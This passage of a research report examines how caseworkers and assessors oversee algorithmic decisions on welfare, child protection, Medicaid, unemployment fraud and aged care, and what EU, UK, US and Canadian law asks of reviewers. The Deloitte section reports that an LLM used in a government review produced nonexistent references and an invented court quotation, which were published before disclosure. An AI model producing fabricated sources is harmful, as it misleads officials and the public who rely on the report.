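Whether this made the system fairer depends on what the programmes do for jobseekers. If they help in the long run, the caseworkers gave Swedish-born jobseekers fairer access to them. If they mainly keep people from applying for jobs, the algorithm's recommendations would have burdened immigrants more, and the caseworkers spread that burden more evenly. The caseworkers also sent a larger share of men (14.3%) than women (12.3%) to programmes, although the algorithm had recommended them slightly more often for women.

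### When the score itself was wrong

The Swedish algorithm worked as its designers intended, but in Allegheny County a fault made a tool display wrong scores, which let researchers test whether staff would notice.

The county's call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from public records about everyone named in the report. The score reflects the risk that the county will later place a child outside the home or receive another report. If the score for placement risk is 18 or more, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

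For a time, some of the database queries wrongly returned zero, so the data given to the model could understate a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those the screeners saw. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

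The screeners could notice a doubtful score without understanding the model, because they had heard what the caller said and could open the same records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study that they could still see the correct history. A score of 4 would clearly look odd if the file listed several earlier investigations.

Most of the wrong scores in the study were close to the right ones, so it provides weaker evidence about large errors. Scores counted as wrong if they differed from what the model should have produced, so the comparison would not show whether the intended scores were a poor guide to a child's safety.

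Requiring approval had a different effect in Sweden. During the period Rambjer studied, caseworkers needed a committee's consent to move someone into job search assistance against the algorithm's advice, and none of these moves appear in the data. An approval step can stop justified overrides as well as careless ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of task, which helps explain why studies of overrides disagree. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with an answer that someone could in principle know today, such as a medical diagnosis. In forecasting tasks, they have more often found algorithm aversion, a tendency to stop following a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Every forecasting tool makes visible mistakes because the future is uncertain, so staff may abandon one that still predicts better than they do. Questions about benefit rules are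 the first kind of task, and the Swedish predictions are the second.

### Better decisions without following the score

A child welfare trial in another US county shows that a risk score can help even when staff do not act as it implies. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years.

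The tool used a family's history with child protection but no information about the new allegation, so staff had good reasons to depart from its recommendation. State law required an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family had no history and a low score, and did not allow an investigation if the new report did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, however high the score.

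When the teams could see the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, and the evidence for that drop is slightly stronger.

When the teams had a score, they investigated different families, but not more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the teams had no score. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards.

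In their meeting notes, teams with the score wrote more about siblings and custody, and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" more often. Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it saved staff from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

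This is consistent with the Swedish result, because staff can do better with a tool than without it and still do worse than the tool alone. The Colorado trial compared staff who had a score with staff who had none, while Rambjer compared staff who had a recommendation with the recommendation alone.

Grimon and Mills could not test the tool by itself because the law ruled that out, so they estimated how it would have performed. They assumed that the tool would pick the 30% of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, in the tool's favour, that children whom staff investigated but the tool would have skipped would have been no worse off without a visit. Under realistic assumptions, staff with the tool still did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The claim in the paper's summary that people and algorithm together would outperform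 automation is therefore firmer than this estimate supports. The evidence was clearer that the tool alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

The teams decided not to investigate some children who had the highest possible score. When they made this decision without the tool, the children later came to far more harm than average, but when they had the tool, the harm was close to average. Teams that could see the score still overrode it in some cases, but they seem to have become better at choosing which ones.

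*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another recent trial, in which staff moved closer to the score. The trial randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the highest-risk children received services or went into foster care, and fewer children were reported again. Grimon and Mills warn that fewer reports do not always mean less harm, because reports depend on who is in contact with the family. But in both trials, staff with discretion made better use of a score than a count of how often they agreed with it would show.

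### What staff do when they disagree

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, about 207 reports of maltreatment. Unlike outcome data, transcripts can show what people say to each other when a score surprises them. The county used a similar tool and gave randomly selected teams access to it.

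The staff paid most attention to very high and very low scores. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a score of 8 or 12 did not support either choice. One caseworker called the middle scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later entered care, which could have helped, but nobody discussed it.

When an extreme score matched the team's view, staff noted it with satisfaction. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score they agreed with. Staff scrutinized scores they disagreed with much more, and directed nearly all of that scrutiny at the tool. They said that it gave too much weight to the past or to particular risks such as alcohol, or that it had no information about the family's present situation. One said of the scores, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

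Many of these objections were reasonable. The tool did not use the new report, so it could not take account of a recent injury or a divorce. In one case the team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. But some of the staff's explanations were wrong. One caseworker said a family's score was low because their only record was a drink-driving charge, but the tool had no data on parents' criminal records. Staff can easily invent such an explanation after seeing a score, and nothing in the meeting would show that it was wrong.

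The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, the team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but a score of 16 led them to look again at cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a report of alleged sexual abuse, a score of 20 led a caseworker to alert the colleagues handling an open report on the same child.

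Across all the reports, the scores had no significant relationship with the decisions. The Colorado trial found much the same pattern alongside better outcomes, so this alone doesn't show that staff were wrong to discount the scores. The transcripts don't record what later happened to the children. They also come from the tool's first months, when staff had received three hours of training and some admitted they had not read the materials.

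The point at which teams looked at the score may explain part of the difference between the two counties. In Grimon and Mills's trial, a team heard the allegation, looked at the score and then discussed the case. In Douglas County, the team discussed the case and reached a view before looking. A view formed without the score is more independent, but people who have already agreed on a decision may defend it against the score. Neither study tested whether the order made a difference.

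The habit of questioning only unwelcome results matters more than the low number of changed decisions, because it makes staff least likely to catch an error they share with the system. If a team wrongly thinks a child is safe, and missing records make the score too low, the score will reassure them.

### When an override is likely to help

In these studies, overrides worked best when staff had information about the case that did not come from the system and that would have been different if the system were wrong.

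The Allegheny screeners met both conditions. They had the call and the records, and they could see in the file a family history that the model had counted as zero. The Swedish caseworkers who learned that someone was about to start a job also met both. The upcoming job made the prediction largely irrelevant, and the caseworkers needed no statistical skill to see why.

A caseworker can have plenty of independent information and still be unable to judge whether a recommendation is right. After half an hour with a jobseeker, a Swedish caseworker knew things about the person's motivation that no register contained. But nothing in the conversation reliably indicated whether a course would help that person or waste their time. The caseworker would also rarely find out afterwards, because another office took over follow-up. Under these conditions, a strong impression is a poor reason to override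 the system's recommendation.

The first condition is not met when the reviewer has only the information the system had. The Los Angeles caseworkers were in this position when judging the chatbot's suggestions on policy questions, and could rely only on their memory of the rules. The condition is also not met when neither the reviewer nor the system has the relevant fact, such as income that an applicant never mentioned.

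A caseworker who wants to override the recommendation can apply both conditions by naming the fact behind the disagreement. "She starts work on Monday" is a fact that the system lacked and a colleague can check, whereas "The score seems too high" names no such fact. "The tool gives too much weight to alcohol" is a claim about how the model works, which few caseworkers can judge. An override may also rest on a different aim, such as respecting a jobseeker's wishes. The caseworker should then say so, because data on accuracy can't settle whether the agency shares that aim.

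How much independent information staff have depends partly on how an agency designs the tool. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the agency and its partners chose to give the algorithm only the family's history, so staff assessed the new allegation themselves. Grimon and Mills argue that this may have helped, because everyone knew what the score left out and where their own judgement was needed. Eiermann and colleagues leave to future research the question of how staff would respond to a newer AI tool that also analysed the allegation. Such a tool might make better predictions, but staff would have less independent information to help them catch its mistakes.

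## What has gone wrong where staff could not check or correct an automated assessment?

Staff can override a system for a good reason only if they recognise that it is wrong and are allowed to change the result. They may lack the knowledge, information or authority to do this, and each problem has a different remedy.

Knowledge is what a trained person brings to a case, such as the law on misconduct or the signs of dementia. If staff lack it, an agency can train them or pass the case to a specialist. Information means facts that somebody else holds, such as a claimant's weekly pay or the weight a program gives to an answer. Authority is the power to change the result, which staff get from the law or the agency's rules. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for oversight include causal power, which covers authority, and epistemic access, which requires both knowledge and information.

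To tell the gaps apart, it helps to ask whether a specialist would have caught the mistake from the same screen. If so, the reviewer lacked knowledge. If not, information was probably missing. If the reviewer caught the mistake but had to sign anyway, they lacked authority.

### Home care hours in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of help at home people with disabilities could have under a Medicaid programme. A nurse visited each person and entered answers to a long questionnaire. The software used about 60 of these answers to assign the person to a group with a set number of hours. Until then, nurses had set the hours using their own judgement.

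Many people lost help. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. A nurse could see the assessment answers and the result, and might well have thought 32 hours too few. But the nurse could not tell from the number whether the software had made a mistake or the state had decided to give people in Dobbs's group less.

The state intended some of the cuts, but the software also contained errors. According to The Verge, a vendor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes problems. Another error, in the coding of cerebral palsy, gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. These errors came to light only when Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and the state had to explain how the software had reached its results, which its staff could not do for a long time.

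The nurses did not know how the software used their answers, and they no longer had the authority to set different hours. More training in nursing would not have revealed a missing line of code. Not knowing how the software worked could also affect the answers assessors gave. The Verge described an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, because he had no foot. The answer was literally true, but anyone who knew that foot problems could affect the hours would have stopped to think about it.

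The state could have found the diabetes error without reading any code. It could have entered a set of imaginary patients twice, once with diabetes problems and once without, and checked whether the hours changed. An unchanged result for one patient would prove little, because diabetes might not matter for that patient, but if the hours never changed for anyone, something would clearly be wrong. A nurse visiting real patients had no opportunity to run such a test.

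### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

MiDAS, the Michigan system that averaged people's income, flagged discrepancies. From October 2013 until the late summer of 2015, it could also find people guilty of fraud without any staff member looking at the case.

Suppose someone earns $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging spreads the pay over all 13 weeks, so the person seems to have earned $300 in each week of the claim and reported none of it. Pay stubs would show they earned nothing in those weeks.

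The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not reply in time, the system could classify the discrepancy as deliberate. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, in addition to the repayment itself. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could therefore owe $10,000 before interest.

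Claimants and their lawyers noticed the problem first, because they knew what the claimants had earned. The state later reviewed its fraud findings from this period and published the results in 2017.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

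(A widely quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of part of the automated group.)

If the two groups had started out alike, staff would have had to catch far more than half of the errors to produce the lower rate in the second row. Of every 100 accusations in the automated group, 15 held up and 85 did not. To reach a reversal rate of 44%, staff would have had to drop about 73 of the 85 false accusations and keep all 15 sound ones.

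Staff may have helped less than the comparison suggests, because the groups probably differed from the start. Cases may have reached a person because the claimant had replied or because there was more evidence, and some of those cases would have been stronger anyway. The totals for "some human involvement" also combine staff who investigated a case with those who handled a single step. The comparison is weak evidence of how much the human step helped, but much better evidence that the step was inadequate, since nearly 10,000 fraud findings that staff had handled were overturned on review.

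A reversal does not always mean the claimant was owed the money. Fraud requires intent, so the agency might have to withdraw an accusation against someone who had been overpaid by mistake. But the agency should have made that distinction before it imposed a penalty.

No staff were involved in the automated cases, so a lack of staff knowledge can't explain the errors in them. Where staff did take part, more knowledge of unemployment law would have helped those who confused a discrepancy with fraud. Many would also have needed the weekly pay records and the claimant's account. The agency could evidently recognise bad findings once it examined them, because its own review reversed so many. By then, it had been taking money from people's wages and tax refunds for years.

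### Aged care in Australia

Australia's aged care assessors often have the clinical expertise a reviewer needs, but the law does not let them act on it. They use the Integrated Assessment Tool, software that helps decide what older people receive from Support at Home, the government's home care programme. One algorithm sets each person's funding classification and another sets their priority, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

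*Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the tool as using a "rules-based algorithm", so it is not AI in the sense of machine learning. Aged care minister Sam Rae called the algorithm the tool's automated component in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Melbourne* (2026).

Since 1 November 2025, the law has prevented the assessment delegate, who formally makes the decision, from changing the classification. At a Senate hearing covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. A health department official answered that the delegate checks that the assessor has completed the tool properly. On this account, the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately,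 but does not decide what the algorithm does with those answers.

An assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. Assessors can write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. If an assessor notes that a man with dementia gets up at night, forgets his walking frame and falls, the note can shape his support plan, which sets out how to use the funding, but it cannot change how much funding he gets. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that the tool captures dementia combined with a risk of falls badly, and that assessors cannot see the algorithm's internal logic. They therefore lack some of the information needed to check a result, as well as the authority to change it.

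#### The department's defence

The department says the old system was unfair because it left so much to the assessor. People with similar needs could get very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Some of this difference may reflect who applied, but it is large enough to take seriously. The Swedish study of jobseekers also shows that overrides can make decisions worse.

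But an assessor who has spent three hours with someone may know a useful reason for an override that the algorithm never received, such as the man's falls at night. Instead of banning overrides, an agency could have a second clinician review each one, which would preserve some consistency.

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has also blamed assessors for wrong results. Assessors do make mistakes, and officials told the hearing that about 24% of assessments took place over the phone, where it is harder to see how someone moves. But assessor error cannot explain a wrong result when every answer is right and the algorithm gives too little weight to one of them. Checking the answers again would produce the same classification. An assessor who thinks a result is unsafe may also be tempted to exaggerate an answer, which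 could help the person being assessed but would distort the data the department needs to improve the algorithm.

Finally, the department cites as evidence of testing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to revise the classification algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. These accounts can all be true, because a trial can show that assessors understand the questions without showing that the final algorithm turns the answers into the right amount of care.

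Assessors had an override in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people. Officials told the Senate that the government decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. According to HelloCare (2026), assessors had been told to expect an override and lost it without public announcement when the programme began. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of what the group had intended.

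#### How often is the tool wrong?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often Australia's aged care assessment tool misclassifies people. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that the tool combines 11 validated instruments, each with its own error rate, and that these errors compound. If each instrument were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong for about 43% of people (1 − 0.95^11). But the share of people classified wrongly could be much lower, because a small error in one instrument may not change the classification and two errors can cancel out. Finding the actual share would require comparing the tool's classifications with careful independent assessments of the same people.

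Appeals do not settle the matter either. The department told the Senate hearing that it had received about 800 requests for internal review since November 2025 and had finished 181, of which 24 (13%) led to a different decision. Aged Care Guide gives figures that are probably later, with 92 decisions affirmed and 132 (59%) changed. Another 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. The two sets of figures may not cover the same things, and people who ask for a review are not typical. They are more likely to have a bad result, but some people with bad results are too ill or tired to ask.

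In a report of 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes. Public information did not explain well enough how answers led to results, and the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used averaged income to claim back welfare payments. One was to give people a route to review, plain-language explanations and access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body that audits automated decisions. The Ombudsman did not test whether the classifications were clinically correct or estimate how many people received a wrong one.

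The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. Reproducibility is a good test of disclosure because someone who can reproduce a result can also find the step where it went wrong.

#### Giving assessors a say again

The government has moved slowly towards allowing some human judgement. HelloCare reports that in June 2026 it let assessors correct mistakes in their answers and let a manager choose between the two results, but neither could substitute their own classification. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate then passed a bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party opposed it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe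 the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite. It would also allow backdated reassessments for people assessed since November 2025.

An override that can only increase care would protect people from getting too little, but it would also raise costs and could bring back some regional differences if assessors in one place used it more than those in another. The Ombudsman proposed a broader test, under which delegates could replace a decision that was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

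The bill has not settled the matter. In November a Senate committee's interim report again recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Its usefulness will depend on what counts as exceptional and on whether the reviewer can change a classification when all the answers are correct. A separate independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of 2027. The government has set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the classification system, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*.

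### False references in a Deloitte report

The Australian employment department had the authority to reject a consultant's report and the means to check its references, but still published it with false ones. The report reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), a partly automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* refers to media reports of computer failures going back to 2018, which had wrongly suspended or cancelled people's income support. The department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for the independent review and published it in July 2025.

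Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney who works on health and welfare law, read the report and noticed a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague. That book and other works cited in the report did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an LLM, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed.

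Rudge's expertise made him suspicious, but he did not need it to confirm the suspicion, because anyone can search a library catalogue for a book or a legal database for a judgment. In Goldman's terms, the existence of a source is exoteric, even if the argument it supports is not. Judging whether a real source supports a claim takes more knowledge, so checking that the sources existed would not have shown that the rest of the report was sound.

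The original list had 141 references and the corrected one had 127. Checking all 141 at three minutes each would have taken about seven hours. If the 14 that disappeared were all false, checking 20 references at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

The department did not know that an LLM had been used, because the first version did not disclose it. If officials had known, they might have checked the references more carefully. They may also have assumed that Deloitte had checked them, a kind of trust that the Dutch duty to examine an adviser's work would rule out.

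### What each case would have needed

| Case | What was mainly missing | What could have exposed or corrected the fault | Would training reviewers have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Information, then authority | Test cases with known answers, a readable account of the rules, and power to change the hours | No, because nurses could not see the coding errors |
| Michigan, fully automated | A reviewer | A person who checked the pay records and heard the claimant before any finding of fraud | No, because nobody reviewed the findings |
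| Michigan, with some human involvement | Probably information, and in some cases knowledge | Weekly pay records, the claimant's account and a clear test for intent | In part |
| Integrated Assessment Tool | Authority, and some information | Power to depart from the result for a stated reason, and an independent test of the algorithm | No, because trained assessors still could not change the result |
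| Deloitte | A routine check, and disclosure of the LLM | Someone with the job of looking up the references | Probably, if the training led staff to look them up |

More than one remedy is often necessary. If Arkansas had given nurses back their authority and done nothing else, the nurses could have restored hours to the patients they worried about, but the error in the code would have kept producing wrong results for everyone else. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) makes the same point about the Australian tool, that an override does not repair the scoring. Information alone would not have been enough in Australia either, because an assessor who could reproduce the calculation and prove that it was unsuitable would still have had to accept the classification.

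The power to reject a result is also of little use to someone who has no reason to doubt it. The employment department could have sent Deloitte's report back at any time. The law partly determines who must have this power, but it cannot ensure that a reviewer notices a false reference.

Outsiders with a reason to look exposed the errors in Arkansas, Michigan and the Deloitte case. They were lawyers, claimants and an academic who knew the subject. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), which grew out of one man's complaint, argues that agencies themselves must be willing to check automated decisions. In Michigan, this would have taken little work. If the agency had properly examined a random sample of 20 fully automated fraud findings in the first month, it could have expected about 17 to be wrong.

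## What does the law require of the person who checks?

A law on human oversight can require knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or benefit law, or knowledge of the AI system, such as how often it is wrong. It can also require only that a person take part in the decision. Most current rules require a person to take part, and some require that person to understand the system. Few clearly require knowledge of the subject, even though this is what caseworkers lack when they check assessments outside their expertise.

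| Rule | What it asks of the person | Knowledge of the subject? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | Understanding of the system, plus competence, training, authority and support | Unclear, because the Act does not define "competence" |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), article 22 | Real involvement in the decision | Partly, because guidance asks for competence to change the decision |
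| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement | Not stated |
| US rules on SNAP and Medicaid staff | Public employment on merit | Only indirectly, through hiring |
| US memorandum on federal agencies' AI | Training to interpret and act on the output | Not stated |
| Canadian Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The final decision, where the impact is high | Not stated |

### The EU AI Act

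The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists mainly in Annex III. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services (McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also place granting and denying benefits under this point.

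An agency cannot avoid these duties by having a caseworker sign each result. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including some that only prepare for an assessment. A vendor might argue that this exemption covers a tool for summarising case files, even though omissions from a summary are among the hardest errors for staff to notice. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

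Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what the design must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
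- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Almost every requirement on this list concerns the AI system, so a caseworker could meet them all and still not know whether a set of medical records shows a disability.

Article 26 applies to deployers, including public authorities that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Act does not specify what the competence must be in. VDE, a German technology association, links it to Article 4, on AI literacy. On that reading, a course on how the tool works could be enough. But "necessary" could also mean whatever the particular check requires, which would include some medical knowledge for a medical assessment.

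The second reading better fits the purpose of oversight under Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A reviewer who cannot recognise a wrongful denial does little to prevent one. The requirement that reviewers have authority is clearer. Australia's aged care assessors cannot change a classification they think is wrong, so they would not meet this requirement if the Act applied to them.

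The literacy duty has become weaker. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, requires only measures to support the development of AI literacy. It also calls for Commission guidelines on articles 14 and 26, with particular attention to local public authorities, among others. The guidelines could settle what "competence" means.

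### Two people for a face, one for a benefit

The Act's strictest check applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

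A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya allows one of the two checkers to be the person operating the system. If each checker independently missed one wrong match in five, both would miss about one in 25. But the second check would add very little if the same lookalikes fooled both.

The Act has no such rule for benefits. A single caseworker can oversee a system that decides whether a family has money for food.

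### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Systems already on the market by then have longer. For those intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was on the market by then. An agency could therefore buy a benefits tool in 2028 and still have until August 2030 if the vendor first sold the same unchanged model before December 2027.

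Regulators will also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to demanding experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the screen has an override button and that the caseworker attended a course. Someone would have to give caseworkers cases that contain errors to find out whether they notice them.

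### Data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under Article 22, unlike under the AI Act, involving a person can take a decision outside the rule, so an agency has a reason to involve someone even if that person contributes nothing.

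Guidance from European regulators in 2018 requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This comes closer than most rules to requiring knowledge of the subject, because someone who cannot follow a medical report can hardly consider it.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, article 22 of the GDPR might still cover a benefit decision signed by a caseworker if the caseworker nearly always follows a score.

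Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, but the Act sets no standard of expertise for the person checking. The UK Information Commissioner's Office had already warned, in 2020 guidance on the earlier law, that a human "rubberstamp" was not enough.

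The 2025 Act also makes it easier for organisations to take significant decisions without human involvement. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, so these limits matter for disability benefits.

Very frequent agreement with a system is a poor test on its own of whether the human role is real, though some guidance treats it as a sign that the role is not. It was hard to judge the officials who followed medical reports for the same reason. A system that is right in 95% of cases has about a 13% chance of making no mistakes in a batch of 40, and a perfect reviewer should then agree every time.

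### The United States and Canada

US rules on SNAP focus on who employs the decision-maker. State employees hired under a merit system, which selects people for ability rather than political connections, must certify households as eligible. An AI vendor's staff generally cannot. States may delegate Medicaid eligibility decisions only to government agencies that hire on merit, but a person does not have to look at every case, and states approve many straightforward ones automatically.

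These rules give the public an accountable decision-maker, and merit hiring probably helps with competence. But the merit rules do not require a SNAP worker to know about the medical deduction that the 68-year-old in the earlier example was owed, so a properly hired worker may never have heard of it.

The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' own AI systems. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, which can include decisions about access to federal benefits. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They must also train operators to interpret and act on the output. The memorandum does not govern a tool that a state buys for its SNAP office.

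Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. In the 2021 version, a system at the lower two levels could decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, the process had to include specific points for human intervention, and "the final decision must be made by a human". Training requirements on the system's design and functioning also rose with the level, from documentation at level II to compulsory courses at level III and recurring ones at level IV. The directive also required peer review of systems above the lowest level, so people other than the person who signs did some of the expert checking.

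### Green's critique

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely.

Green first objects that these policies assume an ability people have not been shown to have. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges often override risk scores, typically to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it.

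The task is also harder than it sounds, because agencies adopt an algorithm expecting it to predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

Green is right that the policies rest on an untested assumption, but the view that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. The Los Angeles caseworkers could hardly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, which supports that view. But the Allegheny screeners were less likely to follow faulty scores, and Green acknowledges that study as an exception. The Colorado child welfare trial, published later, found less harm to children when staff could use a score at their discretion. Whether oversight works depends heavily on what the reviewer knows, so an agency has to test it with its own staff and system.

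The second objection is that oversight policies make bad systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may, the court needed to know whether it was good enough.

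Oversight policies also shift blame onto frontline staff. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief both blamed the investigators. The chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but they had not chosen to buy such an error-prone system.

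Austria's employment service has praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but has also defended it as only a "second opinion" that staff must review. An agency that makes both claims can take credit for the algorithm's successes while holding its caseworkers responsible for the failures.

### What Green would require instead

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system before using it for high-stakes decisions. He does not want to remove people from decisions or ban algorithms from government.

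An agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was, and Green suggests facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
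|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if rigorous research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

For an algorithm to count as "trustworthy", tests must show that it is accurate and fair at the particular task, and that the agency can measure the outcome properly. Its source code, training data and development process must also be open. These requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. A SNAP calculator built using rules as code could qualify, but most commercial LLMs would not, because their developers rarely disclose the training data.

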